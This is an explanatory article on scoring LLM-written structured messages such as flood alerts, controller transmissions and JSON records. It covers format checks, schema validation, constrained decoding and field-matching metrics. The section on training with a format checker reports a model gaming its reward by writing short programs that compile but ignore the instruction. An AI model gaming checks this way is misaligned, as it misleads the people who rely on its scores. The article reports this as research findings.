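# Automatic scoring of generated structured messages: format accuracy, information accuracy and logical coherence

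## What is a structured message, and what do the three scores measure?

A structured message is a text that reports facts from a source in a required form, with fields or fixed parts. Examples include emergency alerts, the instructions that air traffic controllers radio to pilots, and the data records that computer programs exchange. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, now write such messages. Other programs score whether each message has the right form, whether its content matches the source, and whether it makes sense in itself.

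### Four kinds of structured message

Emergency alerts have an international standard, the *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), published by the data standards body OASIS. An alert in this format opens with its source, status and unique identifier. Another segment rates the event by urgency (how much time people have to prepare), severity (how intense the impact is) and certainty (how much confidence there is in the observation or forecast), and an area segment gives the place where the warning applies. In the United States, thousands of authorities can send alerts, and phone companies receive them in this format. The text on the phone can run to 360 characters, according to *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the FCC, the US communications regulator. Language models have begun to write warnings too. In the experiments of *CrisiText* (2025), a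 dataset for training models in emergency communication, a typical generated message has one sentence on the threat and one on how to respond.

Air traffic control transmissions are spoken, but they follow a strict form. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets their phraseology to remove ambiguity and speed up decisions. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller against the transcript of a real flight around San Francisco Bay. The models reliably reproduced the form of controller speech but fell short on its operational content.

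Humanitarian organisations coordinate relief work through situation reports. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, describes such a report as "a dated, attributed operational document". From 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai, Kumar derived 15 kinds of information that a report is expected to contain, including casualties, displacement, access constraints and funding. Situation reports have a looser form than alerts, since two good reports on the same day can differ in wording, length and order.

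The last kind is the record that one program passes to another, often in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. A schema specifies the record's fields, types and allowed values in machine-readable form. Companies use language models to turn invoices, medical records and PDF files into such records. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) studies a weather assistant whose model must return a main concern, one of five severity values, a list of steps to take, and its reasoning.

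People cannot read all of these messages. The transcript that Ghazanfari and colleagues used has only 36 exchanges, but combining nine models, five prompts, four ways of supplying context and three repeats produced 19,440 generated replies, and a human expert re-scored only a sample of them. Situation reports also require reading many source documents before anything is written. The system in *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) was given more than 1,100 documents on 13 events. The paper also cites findings that the intended readers of many United Nations reports seldom read them. JSON records often go straight into a database without anyone reading them.

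*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation. The share that used human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share that used an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to score or label another system's output) rose from under 1% to 46%.

### The three properties

Format accuracy measures how well a message follows its required form, whatever its content. Information accuracy measures how accurately and completely the message conveys the source record (the data or document the writer has to report), without adding anything. Logical coherence measures how consistent the parts of the message are with one another and how well they follow in order.

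Each property has to be checked in a different way. Yang and colleagues sort evaluation criteria by whether a text is judged on its own or against its input, a target text or an outside standard. Under that scheme, format accuracy compares the message with an outside standard, such as a schema or phraseology manual, and information accuracy compares it with the input. Judging logical coherence requires only the message and some ordinary knowledge of the world.

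### The worked example

One invented flood warning will serve for every calculation on a single message. Its source record holds eight facts, and a language model has turned them into this JSON message:

```json
{
  "station": "Harlow Bridge",
  "issued": "14:20",
  "level_m": 4.2,
  "peak_m": 4.6,
  "peak_time": "21:00",
  "areas": ["Lower Town"],
  "leave_by": "22:00"
}
```

| Fact | Source record | Generated message | Result |
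|---|---|---|---|
| Station | Harlow Bridge | Harlow Bridge | correct |
| Time of issue | 14:20 | 14:20 | correct |
| River level | 4.2 m | 4.2 m | correct |
| Forecast peak | 4.9 m | 4.6 m | wrong |
| Peak time | 21:00 | 21:00 | correct |
| Area | Lower Town | Lower Town | correct |
| Area | Mill Lane | none | omitted |
| Leave by | 19:00 | 22:00 | wrong, and after the peak |

The message is valid JSON and satisfies its schema, which requires these seven fields, with numbers for the two river levels and a list for the areas. The forecast peak and the deadline for leaving are wrong, and Mill Lane is missing. The message also contradicts itself, because a deadline of 22:00 lets people stay until an hour after the river peaks.

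A checker can find these faults in different ways. Only a comparison with the record exposes the false peak and the missing area, because a river at 4.2 m can rise to 4.6 m and a warning may concern a single district. The 22:00 deadline is a fault of both information and logic, because it differs from the record and conflicts with the peak time two lines above it. A reader who knows that people should leave before the water is highest can notice the conflict without the record. Adding an information score to a coherence score therefore counts this mistake twice.

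### How each property fails on its own

A structured message can follow its required format and still contain false information. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and asked for a JSON answer. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, returned records that satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but it got 79.8% of the individual values exactly right. The best result for values was 83.0% on ordinary text and 23.7% on long meeting transcripts. In one example, the source supports "country music artist" and the model wrote "American country music artist". That error is small, but a wrong drug dose would pass the same validator.

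A message that omits required information can also pass a format check. At one point in the Bay flight, the controller had to end radar service and hand the pilot over to Hayward on frequency 120.2. A model that had started acknowledging everything answered "Roger", which is correct phraseology but omits all of this.

The area of an alert can go wrong in the same way, with larger consequences. In January 2025, a wildfire evacuation warning meant for Calabasas, Agoura Hills and part of West Hills went to nearly 10 million people, according to Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025), citing a congressman's inquiry, reported that officials had coded the area correctly but the coding was lost before it reached the federal alert channel. People wrote that alert, not a language model, and it went out through the proper channel even though it was false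 for most of those who received it.

A message can also be true but in the wrong form. If the model had put all eight facts about Harlow Bridge into a clear English sentence, a resident would have had everything she needed, but a program expecting JSON would have rejected the message. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), a study of small language models on mathematical questions, scores correctness and format separately. It extracts the model's answer from wherever it appears in the output and marks it right or wrong, then checks whether the output is valid JSON with every required field, and multiplies the two results.

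Experiments that change the output format but not the task show that format accuracy and correctness are only loosely related. *The Format Tax* (2026) compares models with and without grammar-constrained decoding, which blocks any continuation that would break the format at each step of generation. With constrained decoding, the share of valid outputs rose from 55.7% to 92.2%, while the share of correct answers, counted regardless of format, fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

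A coherent message can also be false. Fadurudeen tested a model that had no access to alerts on 69 replayed cases in which a real US National Weather Service alert was in force. In 26 of them (37.7%), the model described calm or unremarkable conditions, or found no immediate threat. None of the answers explicitly denied that an alert existed. A calm description is consistent with a low severity rating, so a reader could not infer the missing alert from the record alone.

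The hardest case is a source that contradicts itself. Suppose the flood record gave a deadline of 22:00, an hour after the peak at 21:00. A message that copied both times would have perfect information accuracy but fail on logical coherence. Changing the deadline to a sensible time would make the message coherent but lower its information accuracy, because the new time isn't in the record. Neither score shows which of the two original times is wrong.

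Sources can also be false or incomplete without containing a contradiction. Fadurudeen's collection of alerts at first included ten tsunami warnings, all of them test broadcasts. A guidance message that reported one of them as real would have matched its source in the event name and the place, but it would have been false. Kumar had models write situation reports from social media posts, and 85.4–90.1% of the numbers in those reports also appeared in the posts. Yet the reports reproduced only 5.4–11.0% of the official figures for the same day, largely because the posts did not contain them. Information accuracy, as defined here, measures how well a message matches the source record, so a high score does not show that the record is true or complete.

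### Counting facts, with and without a reference

Most scores for information accuracy come down to counting. Precision is the share of the facts in a message that are correct. Recall is the share of the facts that the message should contain which it does contain, correctly. False or invented values lower precision, and omissions lower recall. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

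F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies nearer to the lower of the two, so a message cannot get a high F1 by reporting only one fact that is likely to be correct or by listing every possible fact.

A score depends on what the scorer compares the message with. Scoring with a reference measures how closely the generated message matches a reference message, which people have written or checked and know to be right. Scoring without a reference compares the message with the source record or the required format, or checks its parts against each other.

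Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021), in *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries*, scored 40 machine-made summaries of clinical reports against both the report and a reference summary. Three physicians counted the medical facts in each summary. One system copied the first three sentences of each report. Every fact in its summaries was correct against the report, a score of 1.0, but its precision against the reference summary was 0.44 because the reference left out more than half of those facts. A system trained on such reports reached a precision of 0.59, a recall of 0.98 and an F-score of 0.72.

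A reference thus includes a judgement about what belongs in the message, which the source alone does not supply. But people must write or check it, so one rarely exists for a message that has to go out now. It is also only one of several right answers. Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that two transmissions with different wording can mean the same thing, and that similarity measures give credit for resembling just one of them. In the benchmark of Singh and colleagues, "United States" scores zero where the reference has "American". This is hardly a problem for the flood warning, where each fact has one natural value, but it is serious for a situation report of several pages.

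Two further terms describe how far an automatic score agrees with human readers. Rank correlation measures whether two sets of scores put the same messages in the same order. Chance-corrected agreement, usually Cohen's kappa, measures how often two raters give the same label, after correcting for chance. The two measures can differ. In *Promptor*, Shen, Dudley and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 rate predicted sentences from a text-entry system, and for one system found a rank correlation of 0.88 but a kappa of only 0.54. The human judges, who knew that the tool was for people with disabilities, were more forgiving of its errors in grammar and punctuation.

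### Loose labels

Papers use the names of the three properties inconsistently, and often don't name the property at all. Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand and found that when the papers mention an automatic metric, they state which quality it measures only 21–36% of the time.

Papers define "format accuracy" differently. *DICE* (2025), a method for correcting models' step-by-step reasoning, defines it as the share of outputs that contain the required keywords in the right format or convert automatically into the required structure, which is close to the sense used here. *Instructional Goal-Aligned Question Generation for Student Evaluation in Virtual Lab Settings* (Knipper, Dey and colleagues, 2025) uses it for whether a generated exam question fits its type, so a fill-in-the-blank question must contain a blank. That paper measures valid JSON separately: LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 1.000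 on format accuracy, but only 22.8% of its outputs were readable as JSON.

The meaning of "coherence" varies even more. Shen and colleagues use it for how well a predicted sentence fits the user's request, the actions in the dialogue and the booking process, so it describes a relation to the input. Moramarco and colleagues use it for grammar and fluency, regardless of factual correctness. In one summary from their study, a patient's weight drops "from 201 pounds to 201 pounds", which is fluent and grammatical but impossible. The system that wrote it averaged 0.98 for coherence.

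## How does a program decide whether a message has the right form?

A program usually checks the form of a message in three steps. It tries to read the text as data, compares the result with a schema, and then tests rules that the schema cannot express. A message passes or fails each step, and the pass rate is the share of messages that pass.

### Parsing

A parser is a program that turns text into data by following the grammar of a format. JSON's grammar is strict. Masciari, Orlando and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* that one missing comma or quotation mark can make a whole output invalid. If the flood warning gave its level as `4.2 m` without quotation marks, the parser would stop at the letter m and the program would lose the other six fields too.

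Models often write a correct record but put other text around it. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) tested models that turn doctors' notes into records. Only Llama 3.2 produced broken JSON, by leaving out commas in two responses. Much more often, models wrapped the record in the tag that marks a block of code for display. Some also added a helpful remark. JSON does not allow comments, so a strict parser rejects these outputs, although a person could copy a correct record out of them.

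A message can be valid JSON without matching the required schema. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) had models extract data from web pages. A small model with 1.7 billion parameters returned valid JSON 95.4% of the time, but only 79.5% of its outputs matched the schema.

### Validating against a schema

Most schemas for JSON use a language called JSON Schema. In that language, the schema for the flood warning looks like this:

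```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["station", "issued", "level_m", "peak_m",
               "peak_time", "areas", "leave_by"],
  "properties": {
    "station":   {"type": "string"},
    "issued":    {"type": "string"},
    "level_m":   {"type": "number"},
    "peak_m":    {"type": "number"},
    "peak_time": {"type": "string"},
    "areas":     {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
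    "leave_by":  {"type": "string"}
  }
}
```

A validator is a program that tests a record against these rules one by one. `required` lists the fields that must be present, `type` sets the kind of value, and `items` applies a rule to every element of a list. Other keywords restrict the values. `enum` lists the allowed values, `minimum` and `maximum` bound a number, and `pattern` describes the form of a string. Any field can hold another object with its own rules, so schemas can have many levels.

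If the model writes `"level_m": "4.2 m"`, the text parses, because almost anything can go between quotation marks. But the whole message fails validation, because the schema requires a number and the value is a string. It fails even though the figure is right and any resident would understand it. The schema requires a number so that a program can compare the level with a flood threshold. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026), two of five small models made this mistake with a shop receipt, writing prices as the strings "4.98" or "$4.98".

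The schema also accepts messages with an empty list of areas, a river level of 42 metres or a peak time of "soon". It accepts extra fields too, since JSON Schema allows them unless the schema's author forbids them. A stricter schema could reject all of these, but it could not require the deadline to come before the peak, because JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing two fields.

Large schemas are harder to satisfy, at least for older models. Brach and colleagues' collection holds 93,695 real requests with 25,453 different schemas. Overall, 96.5% of the recorded responses were valid, but the share fell from 98% to 20% once a schema had seven or more levels. GPT-4o-mini had written 87% of those responses. In a later test, GPT-5.6 satisfied 98.0% of schemas that deep. That test was easier because Brach and colleagues had removed very long schemas and cases where another model failed validation.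 Even so, the sharp drop was probably due more to the older model than to the depth of the schemas.

Whether a message passes also depends on the validator. According to *Blaze* (2025), which presents a fast validator, only twelve programs pass every official test for the 2020 version of JSON Schema, and some of those still made errors in its evaluation. *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (2023) lists some validators that support only an older version of the language and others that support only the 2020 one. Validators ignore keywords they don't support, so an old one can accept a record that a new one rejects. Many also skip the keyword `format`, which marks a string as a date or time, unless the user switches that check on. Reports of pass rates therefore need to name the validator, the version and the settings. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports using the Python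 library jsonschema with the 2020-12 version and `format` checks switched on.

### Rules that a schema cannot express

A schema can limit the number of characters in a field, but it cannot count sentences or require the threat to come before the advice. A controller's transmission has no fields at all. For such rules, people write a format checker, a small program that reads the message and returns a yes or a no. Here is one for a flood warning written as plain text:

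```python
import re

def fits_format(text):
    return (
        len(text) <= 360
        and text.startswith("Flood warning")
        and re.search(r"\b([01]\d|2[0-3]):[0-5]\d\b", text) is not None
    )
```

The program checks the message's length, its opening words, and whether it contains a time in 24-hour format. These checks cannot distinguish a deadline from a time of issue.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *REFF*, built a benchmark called FormatBench on this idea, with ten tasks, 24,483 test items and a checker for each task. For a request q and a response r, the checker F is:

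F(q, r) = 1 if r fits the format, and −1 otherwise

The pass rate is the share of requests for which F equals 1. One checker allows at most 42 characters per line of a video caption and two lines per block. Another requires a translation to use prescribed technical terms, and a third tries to compile a program for a chemistry robot. GPT-3.5 passed 99.0% of the time on multiple-choice questions, 45.8% on captions and 5.5% on the chemistry programs, so an average over such tasks depends mostly on which tasks are included.

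An earlier test, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions added to ordinary requests. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a fixed closing phrase, no commas, or an answer entirely in JSON. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of these instructions. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions, but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. The second figure is the relevant one for a warning that must satisfy all its rules at once.

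Zhou and colleagues noticed that strict checks reject some good answers. If an email must end with a certain phrase and the model puts the phrase in bold, the asterisks break the match. They added a loose score, which counts an instruction as followed if at least one of eight versions of the response passes. The versions come from removing any combination of the asterisks, the first line and the last line, including none of them. The loose score raised GPT-4's result per prompt from 76.9% to 79.3%, but it also passes responses that break a rule. For example, a warning that exceeds its word limit passes if it fits the limit without its first line.

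Even some models with only two billion parameters soon scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) then introduced IFBench, with 58 new constraints and 300 prompts, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular constraints and not the general skill. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the new constraints are also harder. One, for example, requires twice as many statements as questions. But their training experiments support the conclusion, because adding IFEval's constraints to the training data raised the IFEval score and had little effect on the IFBench score.

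Most of these tests apply each rule to the whole response. *LIFT* (2026) introduces a test whose rules can apply to just one part of the response. Real messages need such rules because a 360-character limit, for example, may apply only to the part of an alert shown on a phone.

### Partial credit

A yes-or-no check gives the same zero to a record with one wrong type and to a page of irrelevant prose. To tell them apart, scorers break a record into paths. A path is the address of a single value, such as `station` or `areas[0]`, the first item in the list of areas. Let G be the set of paths in the reference record and P the set in the generated one. Singh and colleagues define three scores from them:

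Path recall = number of paths in both G and P / number of paths in G

Path F1 = the F1 of path precision and path recall, where path precision = number of paths in both G and P / number of paths in P

Type score = number of generated values with the type the schema requires / number of generated values

A correct flood warning has eight paths, because it names two areas. The generated message has seven, all of them expected.

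| Score | Message as generated | Same message with the level as "4.2 m" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the schema | yes | no |
| Path recall | 7/8 = 0.875 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| Path F1 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Type score | 7/7 = 1.000 | 6/7 = 0.857 |

None of these scores depends on the values, so the false peak of 4.6 m doesn't lower them. The missing Mill Lane does lower the path F1, but only because the paths number the items in the list. Brach and colleagues replace the numbers with a wildcard, so both areas share the path `areas[*]` and the message has a path F1 of 1.0.

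The type score has a different weakness, which is that it covers only the values that are present. If the model deleted the river level instead of writing "4.2 m", its type score would rise from 0.857 to 1.000. Something similar may explain a result from Knipper and colleagues. The model that scored 1.000 on format accuracy earned only one of five points on another measure, which gives a point for each expected kind of exam question the model produces.

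Some benchmarks combine parsing and partial credit in one number. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, tested 12 models on 2,035 examples, covering 44 tasks and 18 formats. For text formats such as JSON, the score is:

score = 0.2 × syntax + 0.8 × keywords

The syntax score is 1 if the output parses and 0 if it doesn't. The keywords score is the share of expected paths that appear in the output. With one rule for each of its eight paths, the flood warning would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.9. Writing the level as "4.2 m" would leave the score at 0.9, since the text still parses and the path still exists.

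GPT-4o had the highest average over all tasks, 76.0 out of 100. This average includes tasks that a vision model scores from the rendered image. Most models exceeded 90% when writing JSON, CSV or YAML from a description, so the differences came mainly from less common formats such as TOML, a configuration file format. Phi-3-mini had the lowest average, 40.8, partly because it often garbled the marker required at the end of its answer.

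Masciari and colleagues reused this scoring for TOON, a new, more compact format. Models' output was less structurally correct in TOON than in the formats they knew from training, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Jiang and colleagues use "syntax score" for parsing, while Masciari and colleagues use it for the share of correct keys.

### Choices that move the score

The strictness of the parser matters a great deal. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, needed models that could return a verdict and an explanation in a form that a program can read. They tried four formats with 37 models on 15 items, and ignored whether the verdict was right:

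| Required format | Result |
|---|---|
| Explanation first, verdict at the end | inconsistent |
| Verdict in double square brackets, anywhere | reliable for models with at least 1.5 billion parameters |
| Valid JSON somewhere in the output | reliable for models with at least 1.5 billion parameters |
| JSON and nothing else | consistent for only a few models |

The last two rows describe the same skill under a lenient and a strict parser. Biskupski and Kleber used the lenient parser and kept the models that passed at least 90% of the time. They had made the parser more tolerant because Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and put stray spaces inside field names, and they did not want to lose such a capable model so early. Thirty models went on to the next stage. The change was reasonable for a study of verdicts, but they made it after seeing the results.

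Retries also raise the pass rate. If a model returns a valid record 78.6% of the time and its failures are independent, one retry brings the rate to 1 − 0.214² = 95.4%, and a second brings it to 99.0%. But failures are often not independent. Chavan sampled small models repeatedly at three levels of randomness and found that the same failures recurred, so a plain retry helps less than the formula predicts.

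A retry can also include the checker's error message. When Yao and colleagues did this, GPT-3.5's pass rate on captions rose from 45.8% to 62.5% with no loss of quality. LLaMA3's pass rate on translation rose from 52.3% to 61.8%, but its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, fell from 32.2 to 17.7.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as an attempt. Brach and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 through its provider's structured-output service, which completed 2,760 calls. The service accepted 1,056 schemas, rejected 245, and turned away 1,459 calls because too many had arrived at once. For each refused call, the script asked again in a plainer JSON mode. Brach and colleagues report four figures from this one run:

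| How refused calls count | Share satisfying the schema |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 99.9% |
| Use the output of the second call | 98.3% |
| Count only rejected schemas as failures | 89.9% |
| Count every refused call as a failure | 38.2% |

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows. An extra program, the constraint engine, then steps in:

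1. The engine reads the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record.
2. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
3. The system picks the next token from those that remain, adds it to the text and repeats the process.
4. The engine blocks the token that ends the text until the record is complete.

In the flood warning, the schema requires a number after `"level_m":`, so the engine blocks the quotation mark and the model has to begin a number. After `4.2`, the engine blocks the letter m, so the model cannot write "4.2 m".

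Chavan tested the method on 14 tasks, using five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Without constraints, the models satisfied the schema in 11 to 14 of the tasks. With either of two constraint engines, all five satisfied it in every task. The pass rate then no longer distinguished the models, although their accuracy on content still ranged from 0.943 to 1.000 with one of the engines. One task required a web search and an email. With or without constraints, the smallest model requested only the search, which the schema allowed. Another model requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

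The flood schema would accept an equally empty message, with blank strings, no areas and two river levels of zero. Even when every record passes, many values can be wrong. Brach and colleagues took 100 examples in which every record satisfied its schema, compared the values with the web pages, and changed 272 of 858 (31.7%).

Real engines don't always reach 100%. Geng and colleagues tested six of them on schemas from a collection of 9,558, most of them from public code repositories. They report three figures: the share of schemas that an engine accepts, the share for which its output is valid, and the second divided by the first, which they call the compliance rate. These are some of their results:

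| Schemas | System | Accepted | Valid output | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | Model without constraints | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Function calls | Guidance | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Function calls | OpenAI | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | Model without constraints | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | Guidance | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | OpenAI | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

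OpenAI's compliance rate on the hard schemas is 100%, but its service accepted only 9% of them. The rows are not a fair comparison between companies, because OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's own model and the others ran with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. An engine can also accept a schema without enforcing all of it. On the official JSON Schema tests, XGrammar allowed invalid records in 38 of 45 categories. Guidance did so in one category, but it failed to process some schemas in 25 categories.

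Researchers disagree about whether constraints harm the content. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier reports of losses of 10–30%. Geng and colleagues instead found small gains, with accuracy on school mathematics problems rising from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. Schema design may explain part of the difference, because the schema Geng and colleagues used had a field for reasoning as well as one for the answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a small model often needs to write out intermediate steps, and that a rigid schema can interfere with this.

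To measure how well a model follows the format on its own, a benchmark has to switch the constraints off. *DisasterBench* (2026), which tests how models plan a series of tool calls, deliberately does this. It describes the schema in the prompt, does not repair the output, and counts any plan it cannot parse as wrong.

### Training a model on the checker

A format checker can also supply the reward used to train a model. In Yao and colleagues' method, the checker returns 1 or −1 for each response the model writes, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original state. The method needs no correct answers, because the checker tests only the form.

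On the caption task, this raised LLaMA3's pass rate from 21.6% to 95.0%, while its F1 for placing breaks correctly hardly changed (47.3 before, 46.4 after). On the chemistry task, the pass rate rose from 13.3% to 52.6%, but the model had found a shortcut. In the paper's example, it wrote a short program that compiled but had nothing to do with the instruction. The checker could not detect this, and the quality of these programs was not scored because that takes expert knowledge. Training first on correct answers and then with the checker gave a more balanced result for captions, with a pass rate of 75.5% and an F1 of 61.6.

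Pyatkin and colleagues found the same problem in instruction following. After training with checkers as the reward, one model improved from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, models trained this way tend to follow the rule at the expense of the recipe's quality. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a second reward from a model trained on preferences between answers.

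## How are a message's fields compared with the facts they should report?

The flood warning satisfies its schema, but two of its values are wrong and one area is missing. A program can find all three faults if it has the right values, either in a source record with named fields or in a reference record that people have checked. It compares the fields one by one and counts those that agree. Deciding when two values agree is the hard part, and different rules for this can give the same message very different scores.

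### Counting right and wrong fields

The source record holds eight facts. The message states seven, and five of them are right:

Precision = 5/7 = 0.714

Recall = 5/8 = 0.625

F1 = 2 × 0.714 × 0.625 / (0.714 + 0.625) = 0.667

The slot error rate counts faults instead. A slot is a named place for a value, and the flood record has eight if each area counts separately:

Slot error rate = (wrong + missing + added) / slots in the source = (2 + 1 + 0) / 8 = 0.375

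This measure comes from research on dialogue systems, in which a program must put given facts into a sentence. *Stochastic Language Generation in Dialogue using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes a generator for a spoken guide to restaurants in San Francisco, with slots such as name, area and price range. Before training, the researchers replaced each value with a placeholder for its slot, so the network learned to write sentences with gaps. They could then count errors just by checking which placeholders appeared. The test covered 1,848 slots in 1,039 examples.

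The early formula for slot errors did not count wrong values. *Neural-based Natural Language Generation in Dialogue using RNN Encoder-Decoder with Semantic Aggregation* (2017) adds the missing and redundant slots and divides by the total number of slots. Leaving out wrong values made sense while generators wrote placeholders, because the program filled in the true values afterwards. The method could not handle yes-or-no slots, such as whether a restaurant allows children, because no single word in the sentence expresses the value.

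Later work on turning data into text counts wrong values too. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports added, missed and wrong slots separately, on a test set with 4,352 slots. A generator called TGen missed 178.8 slots on average, added 6.0 and got 1.2 wrong, a slot error rate of 4.3%. The separate counts are more useful than the total here, because they show that nearly all the errors were omissions. After training on cleaned data, TGen missed 0.8 slots on average, and the error rate fell to 0.1%.

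Papers that report a "slot error rate" may calculate it differently. Applied literally to the flood warning, the early formula counts only the missing area and gives 1/8 = 0.125. If each wrong value counts as one missing fact plus one redundant fact, the rate is (3 + 2)/8 = 0.625. The rate can also exceed 1, since a message can contain any number of invented facts.

### What counts as a match

The strictest rule is exact match. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) compares each value's full path, type and content, ignores the order of the fields, and repairs nothing. The path matters because a model can copy every value correctly but attach some to the wrong item. If a flood warning gave separate deadlines for two towns and the model swapped them, a program that only searched for the right values would miss the error.

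Exact match also rejects harmless differences, so many scorers normalise both values first, for example by putting them in lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces. But removing punctuation turns 4.2 into 42, so a river level of 42 metres would match one of 4.2 metres.

A softer rule gives partial credit for shared words. The program splits both values into words and computes the F1 of the overlap. The pairs below are examples from Singh and colleagues, with the overlap scores that follow from their formula:

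| Right value | Model's value | Same meaning? | Exact match | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| country music artist | American country music artist | no | 0 | 0.86 |
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | no | 0 | 0.57 |
| ISBN: 978-1-118-90210-3 | 978-1-118-90210-3 | yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| December 1st | First of December | yes | 0 | 0.40 |
| American | United States | yes | 0 | 0 |

Word overlap gives the invented nationality the highest score in the table and the correct synonym the lowest. It measures how much of the wording matches, which is a poor guide to accuracy when one word or digit changes the meaning.

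Comparing numbers requires a tolerance. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for extracting records from PDF files, accepts an amount within 0.1% of the right one. That rule would reject the false peak of 4.6 m, since the right value is 4.9 m, but it would also reject a level of 4.2 m that a model had rounded from 4.18 m. A tolerance of 10% would accept the false peak and raise the warning's F1 from 0.667 to 0.8. The right tolerance depends on what people do with the number, and a general-purpose scorer does not have that information.

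To allow for misspellings, Ferguson and colleagues use Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another, and accept a similarity of 0.8 or more. This suits typing errors in long names but is dangerous in a warning, because "Hill Lane" differs from "Mill Lane" by one character in nine and would pass with a similarity of 0.89.

Comparing characters or words cannot show that "USA" and "United States" name the same country. For that, a scorer needs a list of equivalents, a model that compares meanings, or an LLM judge. Ferguson and colleagues use an LLM judge for free text, and whoever writes the schema can add instructions, for example that "Inc" and "Incorporated" are equivalent. They put these choices into the schema, so each field has its own rule. An identifier then needs an exact match, while a company name may vary. For the flood warning,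 the station and times would need exact matches, and the two river levels would need a small tolerance in centimetres.

Singh and colleagues give each list item a numbered path, so an item must be in the right position to count as correct. If the warning had named both areas but put Mill Lane first, both would count as wrong. An omission can also shift the items after it. The actual message left out Mill Lane, the last area, so Lower Town still counted as correct. If it had left out Lower Town instead, Mill Lane would have moved into first place and neither area would have counted. Singh and colleagues chose this rule deliberately because order matters in receipts and timelines.

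When a list has no natural order, a scorer can pair its items before comparing them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total mismatch, while Ferguson and colleagues ask a language model to do the pairing. *Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) presents a tool in which the schema specifies whether order matters for each list. A flood warning might need both settings, since the order of the steps for leaving a house matters but the order of the areas does not.

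Finally, a field can be absent, or present with the value null, which explicitly indicates that there is nothing to report. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish the two. If the reference has a value and the output lacks the field, they record an omission. If the reference value is null and the output has a value, they record a hallucination, meaning an invented value. The distinction matters for a warning because people act differently on an invented evacuation deadline than on a missing one.

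### Comparing whole records as trees

Field-by-field comparison works when both records have the same structure. If a model puts the peak level and peak time inside a new field called `forecast`, their paths change and both values count as wrong. Tree comparison measures how much two such records differ.

A record becomes a tree when each field name is a node and its value hangs below it. The tree edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-BiEval*, which appeared earlier under the name Table-BiEval, turn the distance into a score:

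Tree score = 1 − edit distance / number of nodes in the larger tree

A tree for the correct flood record has 16 nodes: a root, seven field names and eight values. The generated message needs three edits, two to change the wrong values and one to insert Mill Lane, so it scores 1 − 3/16 = 0.81. This is higher than its F1 of 0.667 because the tree score also counts the root and the seven field names, which are all correct.

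Zhao and colleagues therefore report a separate score for content. They list every value with its path, then divide the number of entries the two records share by the number of distinct entries across both. The flood warning and the correct record share five of the ten distinct entries, so the warning's content score is 0.5.

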